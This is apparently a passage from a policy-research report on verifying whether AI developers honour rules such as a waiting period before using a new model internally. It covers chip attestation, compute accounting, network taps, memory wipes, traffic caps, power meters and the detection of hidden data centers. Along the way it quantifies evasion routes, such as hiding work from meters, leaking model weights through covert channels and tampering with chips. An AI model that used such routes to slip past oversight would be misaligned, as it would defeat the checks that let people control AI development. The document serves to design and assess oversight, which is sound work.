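A verifier who wants to check individual log entries needs a signed record of each request. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern models in use, describes a certificate that ties an output to the input, the weights and the TEE configuration that produced it. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips also keep count of their certificates and record how much computing each one covers. A certificate that combined these ideas might look like this for a single request to the older model:

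| Field | Hypothetical entry | What the auditor can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine and software | GPU 0417, with hashes of its firmware and serving program | Whether a genuine chip was running approved software |
| Weights | Hash of the older model | Which model answered |
| Input and output | A salted hash of each | Whether the text in the developer's log is the real text |
| Count | 48,212 | Whether any certificates are missing |
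| Computing used | 1.3 GPU-seconds | Whether the certificates add up to the chip's full working time |
| Signature | Made with a key in the chip | Whether anyone has changed the other fields |

The auditor could learn which model answered without reading the request.

Certificates would also take up little space. If each were 500 bytes, a fleet that handled 17 billion requests a day would produce about 120 terabytes of them in two weeks. The text of those requests could take up hundreds of times as much.

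A certificate is only as trustworthy as the software that writes it. A server that answers requests may run the same few programs for weeks, so an auditor could review them once and then check for their hashes. But researchers change their code many times a day, and nobody could review every version. Baker and colleagues propose that the developer declare where in memory a job keeps its weights and data, and that trusted system software check the declaration. They warn that the model a cluster really uses could be disguised as something harmless, and they list detecting such disguises as an open research problem. A limited version of their certificates already exists as open-source software.

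### Showing that a model did not run

The count would allow a set of certificates to support a negative claim. Say chip *i* has issued *a*ᵢ certificates when the wait begins and *b*ᵢ when it ends. The developer must hand over *b*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ certificates for that chip. If the count goes from 48,000 to 61,000, the auditor expects 13,000 certificates, and withholding any of them leaves a gap in the numbers. If all 13,000 are present and each names a permitted model, the new model did not run on that chip during the wait.

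The auditor should check that every model that ran was permitted, because searching only for the new model's hash would miss a slightly altered copy.

The argument also depends on the chip having run the certifying software for the whole two weeks. Someone who restarted the chip with other software could use it without adding to the count. Baker and colleagues list several possible remedies. A firmware update could make secure boot impossible to turn off, or a separate hardware counter could go up whenever the chip runs without approved firmware. The verifier could also demand a fresh attestation at random moments, or use electricity meters to check that the chip has run continuously.

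Finally, the certificates don't cover chips that the developer never declared or older chips that lack the necessary features. Attestation can replace much of the evidence about what happened on each chip, but the verifier still needs a trustworthy list of the chips.

A complete set of certificates would show that the new model ran during Anthropic's 14-day wait, because safety teams are allowed to use it. The auditor could at least learn from the certificates how many requests there were and where they ran. The auditor could then demand the transcript for each one, and the company could not leave any out.

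### What is ready and what is still research

Two surveys by Ansari rate how close these mechanisms are to use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) covers 20 mechanisms built into or around chips and deals mostly with training. *Beyond Training*, published in September, covers 20 mechanisms for models in use.

| Mechanism | Survey | Rating | What the rating means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
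| Remote attestation that builds on commercial TEEs | April | Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research |
| The same, secure against a state with physical access | April | Requires research and development | Plausible, but no working prototype |
| Attesting the properties of a workload on AI chips | April | Requires research and development | As above |
| Attesting that a model answered inside a TEE | September | Near-term | About two to three years |
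| A certificate for every output | September | Requires research and development | About five to ten years |

These ratings are one person's judgment. A second rater scored seven of the September mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two.

The technology for running a model inside a TEE is ready for production use, but AI companies have not built it into the services they sell. Ansari checked the documentation of four large providers in May 2026. Google and Amazon offered TEEs for general cloud computing, but neither made them available in the service customers use to access AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI documented no confidential inference. Ansari attributes this to product decisions rather than missing technology. The survey covers what customers can get, so a company might use more attestation internally than it documents.

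Renting the chips doesn't guarantee access to attestation either. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, point out that many rented accelerators give ordinary customers no way to request it. They instead propose a program that measures in detail how a GPU's memory behaves, which differs between kinds of chip. The program can check whether a job is still on the same physical machine, whether the machine is of the advertised type and roughly where it is. This would help an auditor keep track of rented chips, but it would not identify the model running on them.

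### Attesting thousands of chips together

A frontier model is too large for one GPU, so a signed report from a single chip is of limited use. NVIDIA's documentation shows that TEEs on AI chips can now support several GPUs working together. The April survey called the lack of such support their central weakness, but it relied on a 2025 source that is out of date on this point.

On the older Hopper chips, eight GPUs can share one protected virtual machine, and NVIDIA attests both the GPUs and the four switches that connect them. Hopper does not encrypt the data passing between the GPUs, but Blackwell chips do. In August 2025, release notes from NVIDIA (2025) listed the Blackwell B200 for single-GPU use only. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential containers, a later product, also list it for multi-GPU use. All the GPUs on a server must be in confidential mode, and for multi-GPU work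 they must all belong to the same virtual machine.

NVIDIA's newest generation extends the protection from a server to a rack. A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs and 36 main processors, and NVIDIA says its confidential computing covers all of them. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* names Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave among the cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing.

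A 100,000-GPU cluster would still consist of about 1,400 such racks, or 12,500 eight-GPU servers. At a conference in June 2026, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) presented the company's approach to confidential computing across several machines and the problems it had run into. Manufacturers implement attestation inconsistently, and the standards for deciding what counts as a pass have gaps. It is also hard to bind separate components into one trusted system, so that nobody can substitute a different device or pass off one device's report as another's. These problems matter because a verifier needs to know that 72 valid signatures came from the 72 chips that did the work.

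### Chips that enforce a rule

Attestation produces evidence that someone has to act on. Some researchers would also have the hardware block forbidden work. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose placing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could sign statements about them. The guarantee processors of many chips could combine their records into one statement, for example that a model's training used less than a given amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount.

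If anyone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger the erasure of its secrets, including the signing key, and could also blow tiny fuses that ruin the AI chip. The guarantee processor could be set to only report or to also enforce rules. The chip's owner, a group of states or someone in between could control changes to the rules. The processor might block the AI chip unless the firmware was updated every three months or so.

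In one use that Petrie and colleagues describe, the hardware encrypts a model's weights before they leave the machines that trained it, so that only certain other machines can decrypt them. This would suit a waiting period well, because a developer could confine a new model to a few servers reserved for safety testing. The verifier could then concentrate on those servers instead of having to prove that none of 100,000 GPUs ran the model for a prohibited task. The approach works only if the protection begins during training, because an unprotected copy from before that point could run anywhere. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that current hardware can protect weights without special governance chips. It also discusses TALOS, a system that ties each running copy of a program to a single identifier to prevent cloning.

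Licensing is a simpler form of enforcement. A chip would need a signed license, renewed regularly, and would slow down or stop without one. In one scheme that Ansari reviews, an expired license would cut a GPU to 1% of its normal performance. In another, thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip would each check the license and disable part of the chip if it had expired. With 40,000 transistors per block, 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the transistors on an H100. Licensing could also make hidden clusters useless, since chips that never reported to the verifier would soon lose their licenses. Licensing would not affect chips made before the scheme began.

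Most of this hardware does not exist yet. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the guarantee processor, the secure enclosure and ways to form encrypted clusters. It considers both adding equipment to existing chips and designing new ones. Petrie and colleagues expect early systems to adapt the network card that connects a server to the rest of the data center, and to rely on locks, seals and cameras for physical security. They are confident that some version is feasible, but say strong physical security and sophisticated verification "could take several years".

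Ansari cites a more specific estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, with another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. If work began today, enough would be in use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari adds that the opportunity may not last, because imposing such features on the world's chips is practical only while a handful of companies make the advanced ones.

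Enforcement also creates a new danger, because whoever controls the licenses can shut down someone else's computing. Petrie and colleagues would require several states to approve the rules. Baker and colleagues suggest a version in which the developer's own chips grant the licenses and the verifier only watches. The verifier would then know about every licensed chip but could not switch any of them off.

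### The developer has the machines

Confidential computing is designed for customers who distrust the cloud company's software and staff. A developer with its own data center has far more opportunity to interfere, since it can take its time dismantling a server. NVIDIA's protections cover software attacks and basic physical attacks, such as reading the data on a connector, but Nertney and Mandakolathur list sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope. Researchers have repeatedly defeated hardware security features from leading companies, including commercial TEEs, some while working alone on small budgets.

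Hardware flaws are also hard to repair. Baker and colleagues note that firmware updates can fix some, but that others are permanent. They calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The usual reply is that chips don't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces. Ansari compares this to nuclear inspections, which aim to detect violations rather than make them physically impossible. Ansari thinks the realistic attacks from a commercial company would mostly target software, and that existing techniques can in principle deal with them. A state could attack chips in a specialized laboratory, but doing this to thousands of chips one by one would be implausibly expensive.

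That last argument is much stronger for a limit on large training runs than for a two-week ban. A single eight-GPU server provides 2,688 GPU-hours in 14 days, which is plenty for asking a new model which experiments to run, and a developer would need to compromise only that server to hide it. For a short ban, the verifier therefore depends more on being able to inspect seals and camera footage afterward, and on choosing servers that the developer cannot predict.

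### Who made the chip

With today's products, a verifier relies on NVIDIA at nearly every step. NVIDIA installs the key, signs the firmware, supplies the known-good values and may also run the service that checks the report. False reports could pass this check if the manufacturer were dishonest, or if someone else had secretly altered an honest manufacturer's design or factory. Ansari thinks states pose a more serious threat through this kind of supply-chain attack than through laboratory work on individual chips, because one hidden change could affect an entire production run.

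Trusting the chipmaker may be acceptable in a domestic audit. An American regulator checking Anthropic could reasonably assume that NVIDIA would not forge reports for a customer, because getting caught would damage its business everywhere. The regulator would also have legal power over both companies. If the developer rented its chips, it would need help from the cloud company's staff, who would control the machines, to tamper with them. Some of the cooperation involved has a precedent in a pilot where the UK AI Security Institute used this technology to run confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic. The assumption would be weaker for Google, which both develops models and designs AI chips, because the company under audit could also be vouching for the hardware.

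Rival states may have no chip that both trust. Chinese inspectors would have little reason to accept a report signed with an American company's key, and American inspectors would have little reason to accept one signed with a key from Huawei, which has also worked on confidential computing. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole design, letting experts from each side question it, and taking apart a random sample of the finished chips to check whether they match the design. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could speed up this check by examining different layers of several identical chips at the same time. They also suggest that the power to approve a chip's software could pass from the manufacturer to the verifier.

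These measures would take years of cooperation. Petrie and colleagues accept that the first international system would have to use chips made without such scrutiny, and would not be "entirely trustworthy". Other designs avoid the problem by treating the AI chips as untrusted and monitoring them with separate devices.

Ansari's September survey quantifies the difference between the two settings by testing each mechanism against 12 kinds of adversary, which combine three levels of capability with four roles, such as developer or user. Attested inference is adequate against two of the 12, partly adequate against six and inadequate against one, and does not apply to the other three. A certificate for every output is adequate against none and partly adequate against six. No mechanism in the survey is adequate against a company that runs models and has the capabilities of a state.

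### Attestation and the purpose of the work

Even a perfect chip could not detect what someone intends to do with a model's answer. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches a computer system for security holes. The computation is the same whether the user wants to repair the holes or exploit them. Likewise, under a ban on capabilities research, a request would get the same certificate whichever team sent it.

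Attestation can narrow down how a model might have been used by covering what the model is allowed to do. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues that verifying an AI agent's hardware is not enough, and that someone must also verify which tools the agent can use and which data it can reach. During a waiting period, a signed report could show that the new model's agents had no permission to start jobs on the research cluster or open the next model's training data. That would rule out agents running experiments by themselves, but not staff acting on the model's advice.

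To learn more about what the model was used for, the verifier could run a transcript classifier inside a TEE. The developer would supply the transcripts and the verifier the classifier, and neither could see what the other had supplied. The TEE would release only a verdict for each transcript, signed together with the hash of the classifier. This would solve the confidentiality problem, and the signed hash would prevent the developer from secretly swapping in a more lenient classifier. If the TEE also checked each transcript against its original certificate, the developer could not supply invented transcripts.

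The signature would prove which verdict the classifier gave, but not that the verdict was right. It would also remain valid if the company trained its next model on the results of work the classifier had permitted.

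## Accounting for every chip inside the monitored perimeter

A developer could supply a valid certificate and an exact rerun for every entry in its log and still have left some entries out. To show that nothing is missing, it can compare the work it declared with the work its chips could have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this compute accounting. The data center keeps a registry of its chips' activities, the verifier checks the registry, and the data center shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation.

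### Adding up the hours

Say a data center has *N* chips, the period lasts *T* hours, and the declared jobs used *D* GPU-hours. The time left unexplained is

*S* = *NT* − *D*.

If the smallest violation that matters would take *V* GPU-hours, the accounting rules it out only when *S* is smaller than *V*.

On a hypothetical 100,000-GPU cluster, *NT* is 33.6 million GPU-hours in two weeks. If 7% of the computing is idle, as in Dean and Larsen's two invented companies, *S* is about 2.4 million. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and data centers, calculated that 100,000 H100 GPUs could train GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, in four days. That comes to 9.6 million GPU-hours, about four times *S*, so the accounting would rule out a secret run of that size. But almost 900 eight-GPU servers could still run secretly and continuously for the two weeks.

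The verifier can reduce *S* by physically checking some of the idle chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure no chips leave. If the inspectors also see that a spare rack is unplugged, and it stays on camera from then on, the verifier can subtract the rack from *N*. This doesn't work for a server that is switched on but idle.

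Inefficiency is harder to deal with than idle time because it is hidden inside declared jobs. SemiAnalysis reported that AI labs got at most 35% to 40% of their H100s' theoretical speed in very large training runs. Research work probably does worse, since experiments involve more waiting between runs, failed jobs and debugging than final training runs do, according to Epoch AI, a research institute. So a job logged at 96,000 GPU-hours may not have needed them all. If the same program would finish in 80,000 when nothing goes wrong, the verifier has to decide whether the other 16,000 went to a crash, a slow network or something else.

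Some of the lost speed would be useless to a second job, because the chips are waiting for data from memory or from each other. To work out how much was usable, the verifier needs its own estimate of how long each job should have taken. In the design for rival states, Cankaya proposes simulating the developer's hardware, including its memory and arithmetic units, and comparing the result with the number of tokens or training steps the chips produced. This is one of the least developed parts of the design, and Cankaya plans to fill it in when other researchers publish their work on it. It is also the part that matters most for enforcing a ban on capabilities research, because the running time of experiments is the hardest to predict.

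### Hashing everything that leaves

The verifier can also make sure that the results of any undeclared work cannot leave the machines unnoticed. Inspectors draw a perimeter around a group of machines and put a network tap on every cable that crosses it. Taps "can be flexibly adapted to any AI data center", according to Cankaya in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, and a developer could add them to existing buildings.

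Suppose an engineer asks an older, permitted model to shorten a test program. In Cankaya's design, the request travels over the frontend network, which carries requests, files and commands, to a group of perhaps a few hundred chips, and the answer comes back the same way. A tap on this link hashes the traffic in groups of packets, the small pieces into which networks divide data. The tap doesn't distinguish between the engineer's request, a login session and a file download.

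The hashes leave the building on an optical fiber that splits in two. One branch goes to the verifier and the other goes back to the developer. The developer computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else. The developer also stores the original traffic and records which hashes belong to which request or file.

Weeks later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends them over a one-way link into a sealed evaluation room inside the developer's data center. The developer supplies the matching traffic and the details needed for a rerun. Separate machines belonging to the developer, the verifier and a third party each reassemble the engineer's request from the packets, check it against the hash, then rerun and inspect it.

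If all the machines reach the same verdict, a device receives the signal and sends it out of the room with new timing, so that no machine can hide a message in the light or the pauses. Both sides see the verdict, which may only confirm that there was no problem with the chosen hashes. Cankaya cites a precedent from nuclear arms control, a system called CIVET that analyzes radiation readings from a warhead and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passed.

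Rerunning models takes powerful chips, which are too complicated for anyone to vouch for. Each party therefore has a small, simple computer that it trusts, which sends the heavy calculation to ordinary AI chips. It sends them the input but not the recorded answer, so a chip that someone had tampered with could not simply copy the answer it was supposed to check.

With this arrangement, the developer no longer chooses what gets hashed. If someone used the new model without logging it and sent the answer to a laptop outside the perimeter, the tap would still hash the answer. If the verifier picked that hash, the developer would have to produce the traffic and explain it. Switching off the tap would not help, because the verifier would notice that the hashes had stopped. However, random sampling would probably still miss one short answer among millions.

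The design fits chips that answer requests better than chips that train models. Chips that answer requests can work in small groups, each with its own perimeter, but a training run may need a perimeter as large as the whole cluster. The alternative is to tap the backend network, which chips use to exchange data when they work on the same job. According to Cankaya, that traffic is so heavy that taps could probably only sample it.

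A research cluster is the hardest case. If one large perimeter enclosed both the new model and a training job, the two could exchange data without crossing a tap. The verifier would have to detect this later by examining the resulting model and rerunning parts of its training. Researchers also log in, move files, and start and stop programs all day. Cankaya asks readers how feasible it is to require an explanation for every byte that leaves the perimeter, and considers the mix of traffic at an AI data center an open research question.

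Cankaya requires that the whole system cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, and that it take weeks or months to install. Nobody has yet built the complete system.

### A gateway that neither side has to trust

The tap is the most delicate part, because it handles the developer's secrets on the verifier's behalf. Neither side would trust a tap the other built, and building one jointly would not solve the problem. According to Cankaya, nuclear researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding or moving any circuits.

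Cankaya and colleagues presented a way around this at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Their Secure Gateway Device combines a tap with an "active warden", which removes places where someone could hide a message. Some fields in a packet's header, which contains delivery information, can hold almost any value, so the warden overwrites them. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries less information.

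Some header fields have to be unpredictable, or hackers could hijack the connection. If either side chose the random values alone, it could use them to send messages, so the two sides choose them together. Each commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither side can control the result. For example, if the developer commits to 0110 and the verifier to 1011, the device writes 1 wherever the digits differ and 0 wherever they match, which gives 1101.

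Optical splitters let each side check the other's equipment. The verifier supplies the processor that computes the hashes, and the developer gets a copy of the output to compare with its own calculation. The developer supplies a second device that adjusts the timing of the hashes, and the verifier gets a copy of its output to check that the hashes are unchanged. Both sides still have to trust the splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibers fused together. Inspectors can examine the splitter under a microscope.

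The device works only if data has no other way to leave the cluster, so guards and inspectors have to rule out every other route. Cankaya and colleagues designed it mainly for clusters that answer customers' requests, not for research clusters, and it doesn't restrict hidden messages coming in. It also doesn't stop anyone from running a secret job, though it makes it difficult to get the results out.

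They estimate that a demonstration model would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small amount for parts. They expect a 100,000-GPU cluster serving customers at full capacity to send out about 40 gigabytes of data per second. One programmable chip costing about $4,000 could hash that much. So far they have only simulated the system in software, at about one eight-thousandth of that speed, and have not built the hardware.

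The gateway would also let some information through. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that inexact reruns leave room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token. On a fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case in which the cheater controls every answer, and exact reruns could reduce the leak to nearly nothing. A cheater could also send information by faking hardware failures, but only about one kilobit per day.

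### Filling the memory

The United Nations (2025) lists three properties of computing that a verifier could measure: operations per second, memory, and connections between devices. Researchers have run small experiments on all three, and some of the results are discouraging.

A memory check can show that a machine holds nothing it shouldn't. The verifier has the developer fill the machine's memory with random-looking numbers, then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations, allowing very little time for each reply. If the replies keep arriving correct and on time, the numbers must be filling the memory, leaving no room for anything else. A developer could use this check during a waiting period to show that a research server did not contain the new model. The developer would wipe the server, load the older model and let the tap record everything that arrived afterward.

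*Memory Wipes*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, estimates that a verifier would need two to three hours to fill a rack's 500 terabytes of storage by sending the random numbers over the network. The firm instead has the machine generate the numbers from a short seed. Each number depends on earlier ones, so a machine that has deleted one needs a long calculation to recover it. The firm assumes a time limit of one millisecond per reply. The processor it tested can do about 41,000 steps of that calculation in one millisecond, so the firm arranges the numbers to make recovering any of them take at least 65,536 steps.

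At first, filling 130 gigabytes of memory would have taken about 61 hours, because the machine had to calculate roughly 2,000 numbers for each one it kept. Dividing the memory into small sections and filling them in parallel made it much faster. From tests on a server with H200 GPUs, Amodo Design estimates that filling one tray of a newer GB200 rack would take 43 minutes, so wiping a tray once a day would take up about 3% of its working time.

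That estimate leaves out the disks. Amodo Design's test disk was advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second but averaged about 160 once its fast cache was full. At that speed, wiping a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage would take more than 24 hours. Moving the disks out of the computing machines might help, and the firm plans to look into it. The firm also corrected the first version of these results, which made the wipes look faster than they were because it left out part of a security requirement.

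Another problem is that the wiping software itself needs some memory, which the firm hopes to keep below one gigabyte. That is too little for a large model but enough for a list of experimental results. All the machines that can exchange data must also be wiped at the same time, or one could hold the data while another was being checked, and network switches have memory too. Cankaya adds that nobody seems to have shown that a network device can use response time alone to determine whether an AI server answered from its own memory or a neighbor's.

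### Limiting the connections between chips

Training a large model across many machines requires far more communication than running one. During training, each machine computes how the weights should change and shares its results with the others. Separate copies of a model answering requests exchange almost no data. A verifier could therefore cap the traffic between groups of chips at a level that lets them answer requests but makes training very slow.

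Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tried this on two servers with two A100 GPUs each.

| Work | Traffic between the servers |
| --- | --- |
| Answering text requests | About 10 kilobytes per second |
| Generating images | Up to about 700 kilobytes per second |
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 gigabytes per second |
| Training designed to communicate less | None most of the time, with bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second |

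The last row shows DiLoCo, a method in which each server trains by itself and shares its progress only occasionally, here every 500 steps. DiLoCo reduced the total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but an alarm set at one megabyte per second still detected it easily.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge several weaknesses. Their monitor is software running on the developer's own machines, and they call it "trivially spoofable". It took a reading only every 15 seconds. The limit would not prevent training inside a single group of chips, and better methods of training with little communication may eventually get below it. It may also be ineffective against reinforcement learning, because most of the work there is running the model.

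The main drawback of a traffic cap for a rule about internal use is that it cannot distinguish one model's answers from another's. The cap would be more useful for enforcing a limit on research computing. If a company says half of its chips serve customers, the verifier could cap the traffic between groups of those chips and be fairly confident that nobody was using them for a large training run.

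Loading a model onto the chips also exceeds the limit, which could be useful during a waiting period, although Sarbakysh and Moskvin treat it as a problem that needs an exception. At one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte model would take more than 11 days to reach a server, which is most of Anthropic's 14-day waiting period. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest first sending weights to a server that the verifier trusts, which would check that they were allowed before passing them on at full speed. Combined with a memory wipe at the start, this arrangement could keep the new model off every server except those reserved for testing it.

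### Reading the electricity meter

Every calculation uses energy, so a meter on the power cable could help check how much work the chips did. The meter is separate from the chips, and the developer's software cannot change its readings. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much work a developer could deliberately hide from such a meter.

They write the power *P* that a chip draws as

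*P* = *rF* + *P*₀,

where *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy each one takes, and *P*₀ covers cooling and everything else. The meter shows only *P*. The difficulty is that *r* varies a lot, depending on the format of the numbers, their values and the chip's voltage, all of which the developer controls.

For example, suppose the declared work uses 60% of a machine's capacity, and an operation can legitimately use anywhere from 1 to 1.5 units of energy. The verifier has to accept any energy total up to 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. If the declared work actually used only 0.6, the remaining 0.3 could power hidden work equal to 30% of the machine's capacity.

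Kimpson and colleagues measured the real ranges on A100 GPUs and call the result *β*, the most hidden work that the meter cannot rule out, as a share of the machine's declared capacity. In the worst case *β* is 1.16, so hidden work equal to 116% of declared capacity could go undetected. *β* can exceed 1 because chips do some simpler kinds of arithmetic faster than the declared kind. The worst case combines the worst value of each unknown, and these values may never occur together. But they found that a schedule designed to match the expected energy use can still hide work equal to at least 41% of declared capacity.

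If the verifier has much more information, including reruns of the declared work under the same operating conditions, *β* falls to 0.059. On the hypothetical 100,000-GPU cluster, that would still equal about two million GPU-hours in two weeks, close to the amount of idle time the verifier was trying to explain. The calculation also assumes that the meter is perfect and that the declared work took place.

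A meter can still be useful for narrower tasks. The detector that Kimpson tested on GPU supply current distinguished training from other kinds of work without measuring how much computing took place. A meter could also confirm that a rack the developer declared switched off was drawing no power.

### Prototypes and pilots

Several of these parts exist separately, but tests of them together have only begun.

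| Part | What people have built or measured | What is still a design or an estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network taps | Similar devices at stock exchanges and in military networks; early prototypes for AI | The Secure Gateway Device; taps that could withstand a hostile state |
| Sealed evaluation room | Single-purpose systems for inspecting warheads | A room that can rerun AI work and compare verdicts |
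| Memory checks | A full wipe of a small Raspberry Pi computer, apart from its operating software; speed tests with H200s | The 43 minutes for a GB200 tray; wiping a whole cluster |
| Connection limits | Tests on four A100s, including one attempt at evasion | A monitor the developer cannot falsify; tests on production clusters |
| Power monitoring | Energy ranges on A100s | Secure meters throughout a working data center |

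Stock exchanges show that the basic technology can handle a large, demanding network. Cankaya cites the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse, which used 60 devices to copy and timestamp its trading traffic in Frankfurt. But an exchange wants accurate records of what traders do and has no reason to sabotage its own taps.

Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two pilots. Amodo Design is building a recomputation system around a rack of H200 GPUs. Taps will record the traffic, and the system will compare reruns with the recorded answers using DiFR, Karvonen and colleagues' method, which allows for small numerical differences. This will test whether a tap can capture everything a rerun needs, which laboratory tests of DiFR did not have to show.

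Lucid Computing, a startup, runs the other pilot on racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team tries to defeat the mechanisms, has technical authority over the test plan, and publishes the results, including negative ones. This is a good arrangement because a company that sells verification technology would otherwise have a reason to report only its successes. The announcement describes how the two pilots work but gives no results from either. Amodo Design's slow disks and its corrected calculation, though, are the kind of negative findings a buyer would want to know about.

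### What can still get through

Even with a perfect gateway, data could leave through the radio waves, sound and heat that electronics give off, or through the electronics' effect on their power lines. Cankaya doubts that anyone can block these routes completely and would aim to keep the leakage below a few kilobits per second with shielding, filters and jamming.

Whether that is low enough depends on what the developer is trying to take out. At one kilobit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to send, but a page of text would take less than half a minute. The evaluation room needs stricter protection, because it contains the developer's weights and data alongside the verifier's machines, and a leak of a few bits could matter. The room could be as small as three racks, which makes it easier to guard than a whole data center.

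The whole design also depends on people. Cankaya assumes that guards will continuously monitor who enters the data center and which devices they touch, and that randomly chosen parts will be regularly inspected. Seals and cameras help, but Cankaya doesn't expect them to be enough against a capable state in the near future. An attacker could practice on a secret copy of the system before attacking the real one. Cankaya and colleagues leave physical monitoring out of their work on the gateway, so their cost estimate doesn't include the guards. A developer that rents its chips would need the data center's owner to let the guards in.

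Cankaya wants any evasion to be either very likely to be caught or "too small to be consequential", but the design does not specify how small that is. Under a treaty about large training runs, the verifier could probably ignore a few thousand unexplained GPU-hours. Under Anthropic's wait, running the new model on one server for a single day could be a violation, even though it would use only 192 GPU-hours, less than 0.01% of the idle time in the example.

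## Work moved to other machines, other models or people

Even if the verifier can account for every GPU-hour inside the monitored perimeter, the developer could still have broken its promise by having the forbidden work done elsewhere. Dean and Larsen list "external compute", along with misclassification, among the attacks that worry them most. Like misclassification, it can happen without explicit deception. For example, a contractor might use its own machines to run experiments for the company, and neither side might think to report them.

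According to published proposals, a developer could move the work to undeclared data centers, rented or partner machines, its own public service, or another company's model.

### Hidden data centers

A large data center is hard to hide from satellites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that the cooling equipment makes it visible, and that researchers can estimate its capacity by combining satellite images with building permits and hardware specifications. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the lower limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller sites are harder to tell from ordinary buildings.

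Baker and colleagues want to find any hidden cluster with the power of thousands of high-end chips, even if it is scattered over many sites. They regard satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, because a developer could put the chips underground or in what looks like another kind of facility. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) make the pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency, so verification has to cover small data centers too. They think satellites and spies can limit how much a state leaves out of its declarations, but cannot reliably show what a rival's data centers are computing.

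A state could try to hide a site under water or underground. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that training on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s is feasible under water, but only under demanding conditions. An underwater site is easiest to detect during construction, because the pressure vessels come from few companies and the ships that lay power cables can be tracked. Underground sites are easier to maintain, and their construction can pass for mining.

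Smaller sites may show up in electricity data. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) looks for sites with as few as 16 H100s, about the largest cluster that could go unregistered under a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. With cooling, 16 H100s draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households, so Parshall considers it very unlikely that such a site would be in a private home. Many businesses use that much, but most close at night, while a training site runs around the clock. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six typically had an average load above 90% of their peak.

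Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year at some 4,000 sites. Parshall estimates that each site used 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility BC Hydro compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded, and eventually reduced the theft by more than 80%.

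The method cannot directly detect a site that shares a meter with a much larger electricity user. Inspectors would have to visit the possible hosts. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios this would take about 30,000 visits a year, roughly as many as the US workplace safety agency makes now. The estimate assumes that there is a network of hidden sites and that inspectors need to find only one. If 300 of 100,000 possible host buildings hid chips, about 1,000 random inspections would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one building did, the same chance would require 95,000 inspections.

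### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart would track chips instead of searching for buildings, partly because about 500 data centers worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity and could host part of a scattered cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the location and owner of a random sample of chips, from the factory until their destruction. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips is feasible because TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need. Inspectors would then have to search only for chips sold before tracking began.

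Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Another 1.1 million were in China, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers covered only 15% of the chips.

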